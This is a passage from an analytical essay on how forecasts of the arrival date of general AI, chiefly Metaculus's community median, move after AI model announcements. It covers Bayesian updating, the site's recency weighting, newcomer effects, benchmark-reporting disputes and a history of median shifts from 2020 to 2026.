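A law that would restrict large training runs from 2032 could instead push the 75% date back by years without affecting the median or the 25% date. Someone who watched only the median would conclude that forecasters had ignored both announcements.

When the median moves, other dates in the distribution may move more. In the table above, a ratio of 1.1 brings the 25% date forward by about three weeks, the median by two months and the 75% date by half a year. The late dates move furthest because the probability is thinnest there, so making up the same number of percentage points takes a longer stretch of time.

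### Why tomorrow's medians need not average out to today's

The averaging rule applies to the chance of arrival by any fixed date, but not generally to median dates. Suppose the forecaster in the two-world example will learn tomorrow which world is real. The median wait will then be either two years or ten, with even odds. Those average to six years, but today's median is 4.06 years. The chance of arrival within 4.06 years does follow the rule, because it will become either 75% or 25%, which average to today's 50%.

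The reason is that today's probability is a weighted average of the probabilities that would follow each possible piece of news, whereas the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Where the distribution is thin, a small loss of probability makes that date much later. Good and bad news that change the probabilities by equal amounts can therefore change the median by unequal amounts. Two equally likely signals with ratios of 1.5 and 0.67 would give medians of 3.41 and 4.91 years, which average 4.16. The mean wait doesn't have this problem. Today it is 8.66 years, which is also the average of the means in the two worlds, 2.89 and 14.43 years.

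A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median number of months between two events need not equal the gap between their median dates, even if one consistent person answers every question. The gap between Metaculus's median dates for weakly general AI and for the harder general AI system is therefore not a forecast of how long the second will take after the first.

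Yudkowsky has mocked people who revise slowly in a predictable direction, arguing that a rational forecaster would have made the whole revision at once. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that a forecast only has to equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probability. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of evidence will probably favour Macron too and raise the forecast to 63%, but it may go against him and lower it to 54%. If the good news is twice as likely as the bad, the average is still 60%, so the forecaster has no reason to raise the forecast before the evidence arrives, even though it will probably rise.

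Lewis says that forecasts of years often drift for the same reason, since most of them have a long late tail. In the two-world example, for instance, the expected announcement has a 94.5% chance of happening, and it would soon move the median from 4.06 years to 3.89. If it doesn't happen, the median will jump to 8.75. Moving the median to 3.89 today would be a mistake, because it would ignore the 5.5% chance of that jump. A run of revisions towards earlier dates is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly, unless there are enough questions to show that the forecasts were also wrong on average.

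It is also hard to show from a list of dates alone that a forecaster has revised too often. For probabilities, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a rational forecaster's total movement (the sum of the squared changes) must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. No such limit exists when a forecaster reports only the expected value of a quantity. An outsider doesn't know how wide the underlying distribution is, so any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person. The same is presumably true of medians. Tests for over- and underreaction therefore work better with probabilities, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

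### How far to trust a company's account of itself

So far we have assumed that the news is true and complete. A company's announcement about its own model is weaker evidence than the achievement it describes. Suppose that a real breakthrough has a 60% chance in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that a company without a breakthrough produces an equally impressive announcement half the time, by picking a favourable test. The chance of seeing the announcement is then 80% in the fast world and 60% in the slow one, and the ratio drops to 1.33. The announcement lowers the median from 4.06 years to 3.58, whereas a confirmed breakthrough would have lowered it to 2.71.

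Announcements can usually present results selectively without saying anything false. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, begins with near-perfect scores on a mathematics benchmark, a hacking benchmark and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played without instructions. A table much further down gives Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. A forecaster who reads only the opening will overestimate how much general progress the model represents.

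Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory, and 99.9% with a different one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second harness preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, well above its best result on the standard one.

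OpenAI had argued for such a harness five weeks before the launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since its products keep that information and a person playing the games would remember it too. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison, and that a future AGI should be able to manage without the extra help.

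The trouble started when people compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, which ran on the standard harness, and mentions Astra's different harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% came from settings that OpenAI had described in July, and a forecaster who had read about them should already have accounted for their effect.

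Which score to use depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The question about weakly general AI concerns what a software system can do, and its criteria don't seem to rule out a harness with a good memory. Anyone testing whether Astra could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* would sensibly use the better harness, so the 99.9% is more relevant there. The forecaster should use the 62.7% to judge how fast models are improving. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so neither score depends on OpenAI's word, but the forecaster should still count them as one piece of news because they describe the same model.

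Several of OpenAI's other figures changed within hours, according to Forlini (2026), who compared archived copies of the launch post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's mathematics score dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models properly.

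Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better numbers help with marketing. They also complained that OpenAI had published hardly any details of its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal because the model version and test settings often still change just before a launch. The ARC-AGI-3 figure fits his explanation fairly well. An early draft for journalists had 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured with the second harness at maximum effort, and 99.9% is its result two effort settings lower. OpenAI says in its post that it reports the best score at any effort level.

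Forlini points out that high scores help a company win customers and recruit engineers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Such incentives make a favourable announcement more likely in both worlds, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. They can also affect a benchmark that looks independent. OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024 and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems on which earlier models had managed less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development, and that Epoch AI, which ran it, had apparently been told not to disclose this until the day of the presentation. The funding was a reason to wait for a test that OpenAI had no part in, though it didn't show that the score was false.

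By the averaging rule, a forecaster who expects a company's numbers to shrink when others check them should discount them on the day of the announcement. If the numbers hold up, the forecaster should move the forecast a little further towards the early dates. If the company corrects them, the forecaster should return to the forecast from before the announcement and revise it using the new figures, since the old ones are no longer evidence about when weakly general AI will arrive.

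Sometimes the claim is itself a date, as when a chief executive says that AGI will arrive in 2028. If a forecaster's median is 2035, the new median need not lie between the two dates. *Updating Toward the Signal*, a paper in economic theory, proves the equivalent result for expected values. If the forecaster had expected the executive to say 2027, as he did last year, then 2028 is news of a delay, and the median should move later than 2035.

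## How separate forecasts become one published median

The revisions described so far were one forecaster's. Metaculus's median comes from about 1,700 people, many of whom don't update their forecasts on the day of an announcement. How far the median moves depends on who updates and how much weight the site gives them.

### Newer forecasts count for more

A user forecasts a date by moving sliders that shape a probability curve, and can combine up to five curves. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest (rank 1) to newest. The forecast with rank k has a weight proportional to e^√k, where e is about 2.718.

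Metaculus also gives a rule of thumb that on a question with n forecasters, about √n of them have to forecast or revise before the community prediction changes substantially. This follows from the formula. Going back √n places from the newest forecast lowers the square root of the rank by about one half, so that forecast has e^(−1/2), or 61%, of the newest one's weight. The newest √n forecasts hold about 40% of the total weight, whether the question has 300 forecasters or 3,000.

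The table shows the results of applying the formula to the weakly general AI question in April 2022, when it had 354 forecasters, and in June 2026, when it had about 1,700.

| Newest forecasts | Share of the weight, 354 forecasters | Share of the weight, 1,700 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 41 | 69% | 40% |
| 56 | 81% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 72% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 92% |

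With 1,700 forecasters, the newest 56 forecasts together have as much weight as the other 1,644. The older half together hold less than 0.001% of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the median is about as noisy as one taken from 160 equally weighted forecasters, so it represents fewer opinions than the number of forecasters shown on the page.

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the community prediction a "time-weighted aggregation", but the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. A year-old forecast still has about 95% of the newest one's weight if only four people have forecast since. If a hundred people forecast in one afternoon, a forecast from that morning loses about 70% of its weight by the evening.

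The newest forecast counts about 21 times as much as the average one, so people who visit often have much more influence. A user can regain that weight by submitting the same forecast again. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that does this with today's date, because some forecasts "grow stale".

Recency weighting can noticeably change the median. *Advanced*, a guide to the MetaculR software package for analysing the site's data, shows a yes-or-no question whose recency-weighted median was 72% and unweighted median 78%. On the site's resolved yes-or-no questions, recency weighting has generally been more accurate than equal weighting. Nobody can check whether the same is true of the weakly general AI question until it resolves.

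### Combining the curves

For a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of everyone's probabilities. For a date question, each person supplies a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus doesn't explain in its FAQ how it combines these curves, but the ordinary method is to average, for each date, everyone's probability that the event will have happened by then. The calculations below assume that method.

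The alternative is to take the median of everyone's median dates. Suppose one group of forecasters has the fast world's distribution from the earlier example, with a median wait of two years, and the other has the slow world's, with a median wait of ten. If each group holds half the weight, the averaged distribution has a median wait of 4.06 years. If the fast group's share rises to 60%, that median falls to 3.41 years. The median of medians would stay at ten years until the fast group held half the weight, then drop to two.

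A single forecaster would need news with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to move their median from 4.06 years to 3.41. A crowd's median moves the same amount if ten percentage points of weight shift from the slow group to the fast one, even if no one in either group has learned anything. Readers can't tell from the published median which of the two happened.

Averaging limits the influence of any one person. With 1,700 forecasters, a newcomer who is certain that the system will arrive before the current median date raises the chance of arrival by then from 50% to 50.6%. Metaculus's June 2026 forecast put about one percentage point of probability on each month near the median, so this change moves the median by less than three weeks. Forty such newcomers in a week would move it much further.

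### Newcomers after the news

Metaculus uses an example with three forecasters on a yes-or-no question to explain what happens when people leave a question. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Then Bailey withdraws and it falls to 50%, even though none of the three has changed a forecast.

Something similar may have happened in April 2022, when the median date for weakly general AI moved about six years closer. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) attributed the move to recent AI papers. A commenter on the post counted 60 more forecasters within a few days, an increase of about 20%. He suspected that the papers and alarmed discussion on blogs and forums had drawn them in, but he couldn't tell whether they were responding thoughtfully to the papers or following the crowd.

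If those 60 newcomers made the most recent 60 of the 354 forecasts, their forecasts carried 83% of the weight. Their share was probably lower, because some existing forecasters must have revised their forecasts in the same days. But even if 60 existing forecasters did so, and their forecasts were evenly mixed with the newcomers', the newcomers' share was still about half.

Another commenter on Leong's post, Basil Halperin, asked whether existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or new ones with earlier dates had joined. He thought both would be informative, but that on a forecasting site the second could be "just" a change in composition. People who already expect AI soon are more likely to read about a new model and look up the question. Their arrival shows that the announcement attracted attention, but it is much weaker evidence about the date than a revision by someone who had expected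 a long wait.

To see how large the effect could be today, suppose the fast and slow groups each hold half the weight among 1,700 forecasters. Then 41 newcomers arrive, all with the fast group's distribution. The newcomers are 2.4% of the crowd but hold about 40% of the weight, so the median wait falls by nearly 14 months, from 4.06 years to about 2.9. If every forecaster had equal weight, it would fall by about one month.

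Newcomers can also gradually gain most of the weight in the median. By February 2025, 1,523 people had answered Anthony's question, and by August the count had reached 1,674. If none of the earlier forecasters had revised in those six months, the 151 newcomers would have held 86% of the weight by the end. Many people surely did revise, so the true share was lower, but the difference between medians six months apart still partly reflects a change in who was forecasting.

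A change of crowd does not necessarily make the forecast worse. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, by a Metaculus employee, recalculated the community prediction on yes-or-no questions with one user left out at a time. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the prediction's accuracy score by no more than 2%. The average user made the score slightly worse, but the average contribution improved it, because a small number of people forecast on very many questions and most of them helped. A crowd of first-time visitors would therefore probably forecast less accurately than the regulars, although the analysis was exploratory and did not include date questions.

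An inaccurate forecast can still improve the median if it moves it in the right direction. If the median is 90% and should be 70%, a newcomer who forecasts 5% may help. Likewise, the newcomers in April 2022 could have been individually too extreme and still have moved the median closer to the truth.

### Forecasts that nobody revises

The median responds slowly to an announcement when few people return to the question, because old forecasts still count. The first ten people to revise hold only 12% of the weight, and the rest still belongs to forecasts made before the news. Fifty-six people must revise before their forecasts outweigh everyone else's. From February to August 2025, about six newcomers arrived each week. At that pace, newcomers alone would have needed about seven weeks to gain 40% of the weight. Revisions by existing forecasters shorten the delay, and a famous announcement attracts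 far more than six people a week.

If the delay were long on most questions, a move on one day would usually be followed by more moves in the same direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports a slight tendency for moves to continue the next day, mainly on questions with many forecasters, but no such tendency over two days. Its author had little confidence that this result applied to any particular question. A question that closes in 2200 could well be slower than most because its forecasters have less reason to check it daily.

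People who copy the crowd can prolong the delay. The question has been open since 2020, so newcomers see the community's curve before drawing their own, unless they have chosen to hide it. If 41 people roughly copy that curve the morning after an announcement, they give 40% of the weight to an opinion formed before the news. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* found that forecasts almost identical to the community prediction could have a surprisingly large effect on its accuracy, and suggests that such forecasts make the prediction slower to change.

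The median can also stay the same even when the best-informed people have changed their minds. Suppose ten experts in the same evenly divided crowd of 1,700 move from the slow group to the fast one. The median wait falls from 4.06 years to 3.66. If ten members of the slow group then reaffirm their forecasts, the median returns to 4.1 years, and someone who checked the chart only before and after these changes would see almost no difference.

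Metaculus users can't give their forecasts more weight by staking more on them. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that "some random person" therefore counts as much as an expert. The post replies that one vote per person also limits the influence of cranks, who might stake a great deal on an absurd number.

In quiet months, a forecast that nobody updates stays on the same calendar date, so a flat line on Metaculus's chart could mean that forecasters have raised their hazard rates, or only that they haven't looked at the question. Scores give them little immediate reason to look, because they arrive only after a question resolves.

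### What Metaculus has changed since 2020

The weighting formula appears to be the same one people quoted in 2022, but Metaculus has changed which forecasts it includes. Users can now withdraw a forecast, which removes it from the community prediction from that day on. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. This removes stale forecasts from a one-year question, but Anthony's question runs from January 2020 to January 2200, so under the default setting a forecast stays in place for 18 years.

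Metaculus used to calculate a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by their track records, but retired it in November 2024. The loss of accuracy was probably small. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. But readers can no longer compare the two on a current AI question to see whether people with good records disagree with the crowd.

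In *Updates to Metaculus API*, christian told programmers who download the site's data that the community prediction would appear under the name "recency_weighted", and that the old field for an unweighted version would be removed. Comparing the weighted and unweighted versions would have been useful after a burst of newcomers, since a large gap suggests that recent forecasters differ from earlier ones.

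Automated forecasters have had no documented effect on the long-range AI questions. Metaculus runs a forecasting competition for bots but excludes them from the community prediction by default, and the sidebar notes when a figure includes them. Without this exclusion, recency weighting would give 41 bots that forecast every hour about 40% of the weight on a question with 1,700 forecasters, because they would almost always occupy the newest 41 places. The rule doesn't cover a person who asks a chatbot for a date and enters the answer under their own name.

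### How markets, surveys and panels register the same news

In a betting market, one trader with enough money can move the price. Halperin argued in a comment on Leong's post that in a real-money market it doesn't matter whether a move comes from old participants or new ones, presumably because existing traders can profit by betting against a newcomer they think is wrong. On Metaculus, older forecasts lose weight to newcomers' forecasts unless the people who made them return to update them.

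Market prices reflect traders' forecasts less well for distant dates, because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and that money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays a dollar at the end of the ten years if AGI has arrived is worth buying only below 41 cents. Betting against it is worthwhile only above 73 cents. In between, a trader who means to hold the contract to the end does better with a savings account. For a one-year contract with the same 60% chance, the range is 58 to 62 cents. News that changes the true chance by ten percentage points should therefore move the one-year price, but it may leave the ten-year price where it was. The range is narrower if the market pays interest on stakes, or if traders expect to sell soon at a better price.

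Distant questions also seem to attract less trading on Manifold, which uses play money. Its copy of the harder general AI question had apparently attracted 23 traders, while about 268 people traded on whether "weak AGI" would arrive by the end of 2025, a question Manifold could settle within months. The expected date on the harder question was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, and by April 2026 it had moved back by about four months, to 2036.38. Metaculus's median for the same event, which the site shows beside Anthony's question, moved from July 2032 in February 2025 to June 2033 by October. When a distant market doesn't react to an announcement, the reason may be that nobody has visited it.

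A survey can't reflect an announcement until the next round, which may be a year or more away. By then many other things have happened, so it's hard to attribute a change to any one of them. The sample may change as well. In a growing field, many of the researchers AI Impacts polls in one round won't have published at the main conferences before the previous round. Part of the difference between two rounds can therefore come from a change in who responds, as it can when many newcomers join Metaculus, though over a longer period.

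Panels such as LEAP reduce that problem by asking largely the same people each time. The members all answer within a few weeks, so no forecast is years old, and each member counts equally, however much AI news they read. The disadvantage is the wait between rounds. LEAP's spring 2026 round, for example, came too early to reflect GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September.

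## What the median did around announcements, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI has been as late as 2047 and as early as October 2025. Linking a move in the median to an announcement requires one reading from shortly before the announcement and another from shortly after. Economists call the time between the two readings the event window. A short window may end before most forecasters have returned to the question, and a long one also includes other news.

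The table combines saved copies of the Metaculus page with medians that people wrote down at the time. The 2020 and 2021 medians come from comments on Leong's forum post, and the 12 April 2022 median comes from the post itself. The other medians from April to December 2022 come from *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author kept checking the forecast and adding the new date. The Decoder reported the medians for early 2023 and about a year earlier.

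| Date of the reading | Median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | about 12 years |
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 26 years |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | about 21 years |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | about 14 years |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | 10.6 years |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 years |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 years |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 years |
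| Early 2023 | January 2026 | about 3 years |
| Probably late 2024 | 12 November 2027 | about 3 years |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | about 2 years |
| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | 1.6 years |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years |
| 26 February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | 2.0 years |
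| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 years |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 years |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 years |

The Decoder also gives a median of 2050 for early 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2032 in August of that year. The two figures can both be right if the median fell by 18 years in the question's first months, when so few people had answered that a handful of new forecasts could move it a long way.

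The rise from 2032 to 2047 is also hard to explain. A year in which nothing happens pushes a median later, but only by 19 months in the two-world example, and this median moved 15 years in 14 months. One of Leong's commenters wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 LessWrong post, recalled 2021 as a year of important research that went much as believers in ever-larger models expected. If so, forecasters had little reason to move to later dates because of the research, which makes a change in who was forecasting a more likely cause.

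### April 2022

Around the start of April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. On 12 April, Leong reported that the median had fallen by six years, to 2036. A week later, the blogger Scott Alexander described a drop from the 2040s to 2033.

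The two accounts differ mainly because the median was still falling. If it started in October 2042, as The Decoder reports, a six-year fall would put it in 2036. By 2 pm on 19 April, it was in November 2032. It was 14 June 2032 at 4:42 that afternoon and 6 February 2032 by 5:34 the next morning. Over the following day it moved by only one more week.

None of the three results came out that afternoon, but Alexander had just published his account of the plunge. Some of his readers probably went to the question and added their own forecasts. If so, the last part of the fall was partly a reaction to his account of the first part.

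Alexander thought the three results had caused the fall, but he also mentioned a LessWrong post Yudkowsky had published early that month. Yudkowsky wrote that he had become extremely pessimistic and expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander thought the post contained little new about dates but that its tone frightened people. He worried about an information cascade, in which members of a small community adopt one another's opinions, though he didn't know whether that could move a forecasting site. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, so newcomers may account for much of the fall.

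The forecast may also have been too late before the papers appeared. Another of Leong's commenters, Ryan Carey, said the four tests were already almost solved. Alexander pointed out that the median had also been 2033 in 2020. If so, the papers gave people a reason to revisit a forecast that had drifted too far, and the size of the correction depended more on the drift than on the papers.

The LessWrong commenter thought the chart changed direction around December 2021, which was too early for Chinchilla, PaLM or DALL-E 2 to have caused the change. That discussion mixes the weakly general AI question with the harder one, so the comment may describe either chart. If it describes the weakly general AI chart, the median was already falling from its 2047 peak when the papers appeared, as the October 2042 reading also suggests.

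A modest change in probability could move the median six years, because it was about twenty years away and the distribution was probably thin there. If each year near the median held about two percentage points, the chance of arrival by 2036 had to rise only 12 points, from 38% to 50%. A single forecaster would make that revision after news with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

The median never returned to the 2040s. By 19 June it had reached 9 January 2029, another three years earlier than in late April. One possible cause is Gato, a single network DeepMind presented in May that could play Atari games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Although it was not very good at conversation, it was closer to the question's "unified" system than any of the April results. The median then moved slightly later, to 21 March 2029 by 3 July.

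Forecasters who tried to predict this movement expected a much smaller one. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date top forecasters would, on 1 July 2022, give for the first AGI. The question closed on 26 April, after the plunge, with a median of May 2035 and quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030, earlier than the lower quartile. Only 81 people took part, but they had seen the April papers and still underestimated how far the forecast would move in the next two months.

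### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later the median was 30 October 2027, about 17 months earlier than it had been on 3 July. The two readings are five months apart, so they can't show how much of the change came after the release.

In the next reading, the median is January 2026, about 21 months earlier than in the previous one. The Decoder compares it with October 2042 "about a year ago". That earlier median must predate the sharp drop of April 2022, so the article probably dates from the first four months of 2023. In that period, Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and on 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. The reading could predate the release of GPT-4, which people often credit with the fall.

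The median moved a little earlier than that. When someone opened the Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025, the Metaculus date quoted on its page was 18 October 2025. The quotation is undated, but it fits the title of the LessWrong post, which put weak AGI two years away in 2023.

GPT-4 was relevant to two of the four tests. It could read images as well as text, as the SAT test requires, and the improvement in conversation that people noticed in ChatGPT mattered for the Turing test. Neither system could play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and no one had run an expert-judged Turing test on them. A median less than three years away therefore implied fast progress on the remaining tests.

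That progress didn't come fast enough, and the median moved later. A copy of Anthony's question page with 1,516 forecasters, probably from late 2024, has a median of 12 November 2027. That is within two weeks of the December 2022 median, so the median date had returned almost exactly to where it was before it fell in early 2023.

The forecast wait didn't return to its old length, though. It fell from 4.9 years in December 2022 to about three years in early 2023, and was still about three years in late 2024. Weakly general AI had not arrived by 18 October 2025, and the median that month was 17 October 2027.

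### The o3 announcement

The median fell by more than a year around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December 2024, and the two events may be connected. Saved copies of the question page show the fall in some detail.

| Number of forecasters | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,516 | 12 December 2025 | 12 November 2027 | 22 June 2032 |
| 1,523 | 25 December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 30 March 2032 |
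| 1,531 | – | 30 May 2027 | – |
| 1,554 | 10 September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 5 October 2029 |
| 1,581 | – | 14 October 2026 | – |

The rows are ordered by number of forecasters because the storage dates are unreliable, since an archive may store a page long after its contents were current. The copy of Anthony's question with 1,523 forecasters has a storage date of February 2025, but copies with more forecasters have earlier dates. If the count only goes up, the forecast in that copy must be older than its storage date, so the 151 people who joined between that copy and the one from August 2025 did so over more than six months.

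The copy of Anthony's question with 1,554 forecasters has two storage dates, 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The copy with 1,581 forecasters also has two, 30 December and 2 March. A copy can be older than its storage date but not newer. If 21 December is right, the median had fallen eleven months by the day after OpenAI presented o3. A median with 1,500 forecasters usually takes longer than that to respond, so most of the fall would probably have come before the announcement. If 28 January is right, the whole fall could have come after the announcement.

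So the copies don't establish that o3 moved the median. Forecasters may have been responding to o1-preview, an earlier model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI had released on 12 September. Newcomers could also have moved the median, because the 38 people who joined between the copies with 1,516 and 1,554 forecasters could have held up to 39% of the weight under the weighting formula.

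Between those two copies, the 25% date moved three months earlier, the median eleven months and the 75% date almost three years. The chance of a date after 2200 fell from 1.8% to 1.0%. Favourable news also moves the late dates furthest in the two-world example. Forecasters lowered their probability that the system would take a decade by more than they raised their probability that it would arrive within a year.

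The change in probability was moderate. If the older copy's probability is spread evenly between its 25% date and its median, the chance of arrival by 11 December 2026 rose from 38% in that copy to 50% in the newer one. The April 2022 calculation also gave a 12-point shift, but the median moved six years then and eleven months this time, because the probability was much more concentrated near the median in late 2024.

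### GPT-5 and the slide back

By June 2025 the median had moved later, to 3 February 2027, and by 18 July to 2 May 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. On 31 August, Anthony's question had a median of 19 April 2027, 13 days earlier than on 18 July. Over the same period, the 25% date moved 12 days later, the 75% date moved 27 days later, and the chance of a date after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. Only 11 more people joined in that time.

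The median moved slightly earlier after GPT-5, but the other parts of the distribution moved later. By the end of October, the median had moved to 17 October 2027, almost six months later than at the end of August.

The measured effect of GPT-5 depends on when the event window ends. The date moved 13 days closer in a window ending on 31 August, but more than five months further away in one ending in late October. Some forecasters probably took weeks to decide that the model was a disappointment, as the researcher at Redwood had. But in two and a half months they also saw other releases, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and time passed without a system that met the criteria.

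By October 2025, the median was again within a month of its late 2024 value. The fall around o3 had reversed, as the fall of early 2023 had before it. The remaining wait had again shrunk, this time from about three years to two.

### Two years away, through half of 2026

On 26 February 2026, the median forecast was 20 February 2028. It moved to 11 April 2028, then to 23 June 2028, and by 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. The date had slipped by 185 days in 150 days, so the remaining wait hardly changed, going from 724 days to 759.

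Neglect can't explain why the median date moved later, because unchanged forecasts would have kept it where it was. New and returning forecasters must have given later dates than the forecasts they outweighed. They seem to have kept answering that the system was about two years away.

From February to July, the median date slipped by 1.23 days for each day that passed. That is between the 1 day expected under a constant hazard with no news and the 1.5 days in the two-world example. As a group, forecasters behaved as if the year's releases were about what they had expected. Those releases included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the calm response doesn't mean that little was happening.

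According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the Metaculus community moved its forecast later between 2025 and 2026, while every individual in FutureSearch's comparison who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Different starting points may explain part of this. Someone who predicted in 2025 that the system would arrive in mid-2026 had to give a later date as mid-2026 approached, whatever they thought of the news, while someone whose date was in 2032 had room to move earlier. The Metaculus community included both kinds of forecaster, and half the probability in its February forecast was on dates less than two years away.

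The median for the harder question, about a general AI system, moved differently. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that it was in 2033 in February 2026, two years later than it had been a year earlier. Copies of the question stored by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* show the median moving from April 2033 on 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March, then to February 2033 by 20 June. It moved seven months in 17 days and had mostly moved back by June, so these medians can move a long way without a lasting change of opinion.

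### After GPT-6 Astra

After a calm period, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved 355 days earlier between 26 July and 26 October 2026, to 3 September 2027. The time remaining until the median date fell from 759 days to 312. In the preceding twelve months it had never been below a year and a half.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra falls near the middle of that window. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, wrote on 3 September that OpenAI was releasing it to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. He called its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 the most impressive result. That score is relevant to the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion, so even a forecaster who applies the criteria strictly had a reason to revise their forecast.

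Astra's release is the most likely single cause of the fall, but there are no readings of the median from just before and just after it, so some of the fall may have come in August. Forecasters could also have been reacting to OpenAI's July post on the ARC-AGI-3 settings and the laboratories' accounts of their internal pace.

The question also drew more attention. Comments rose from 565 in late October 2025 to 617 on 20 June 2026 and 682 on 26 October, which is about 7 a month before June and 15 a month afterwards. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800. Those figures are rounded, but even a few dozen new forecasters would be enough to affect the median.

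The harder question's median also fell by more than two years between June and October, although its rounded count of forecasters stayed at 1,900. This is some evidence that the fall on the other question wasn't due only to something specific to that question. The two moves aren't independent, though, because the questions share some forecasters and newcomers to one page may well visit the other.

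Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and that forecast changed more steadily. The median was 42.2 months in the copy with 1,523 forecasters, 32.8 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. It kept falling while the forecast date for weakly general AI was moving later. Only about 350 people answer this question, but the figures suggest that forecasters who predicted a later date for weakly general AI weren't becoming more sceptical about how soon superintelligence would follow.

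Measured as a probability, the 2026 fall was again about the size of the one around o3. If the June forecast was spread evenly between its 25% date and its median, it gave about a 38% chance that the system would exist by 3 September 2027. The October forecast gave 50%. A single forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 to move that far. The favourable news must have been slightly stronger than that, because four months without an arrival should have lowered the chance a little.

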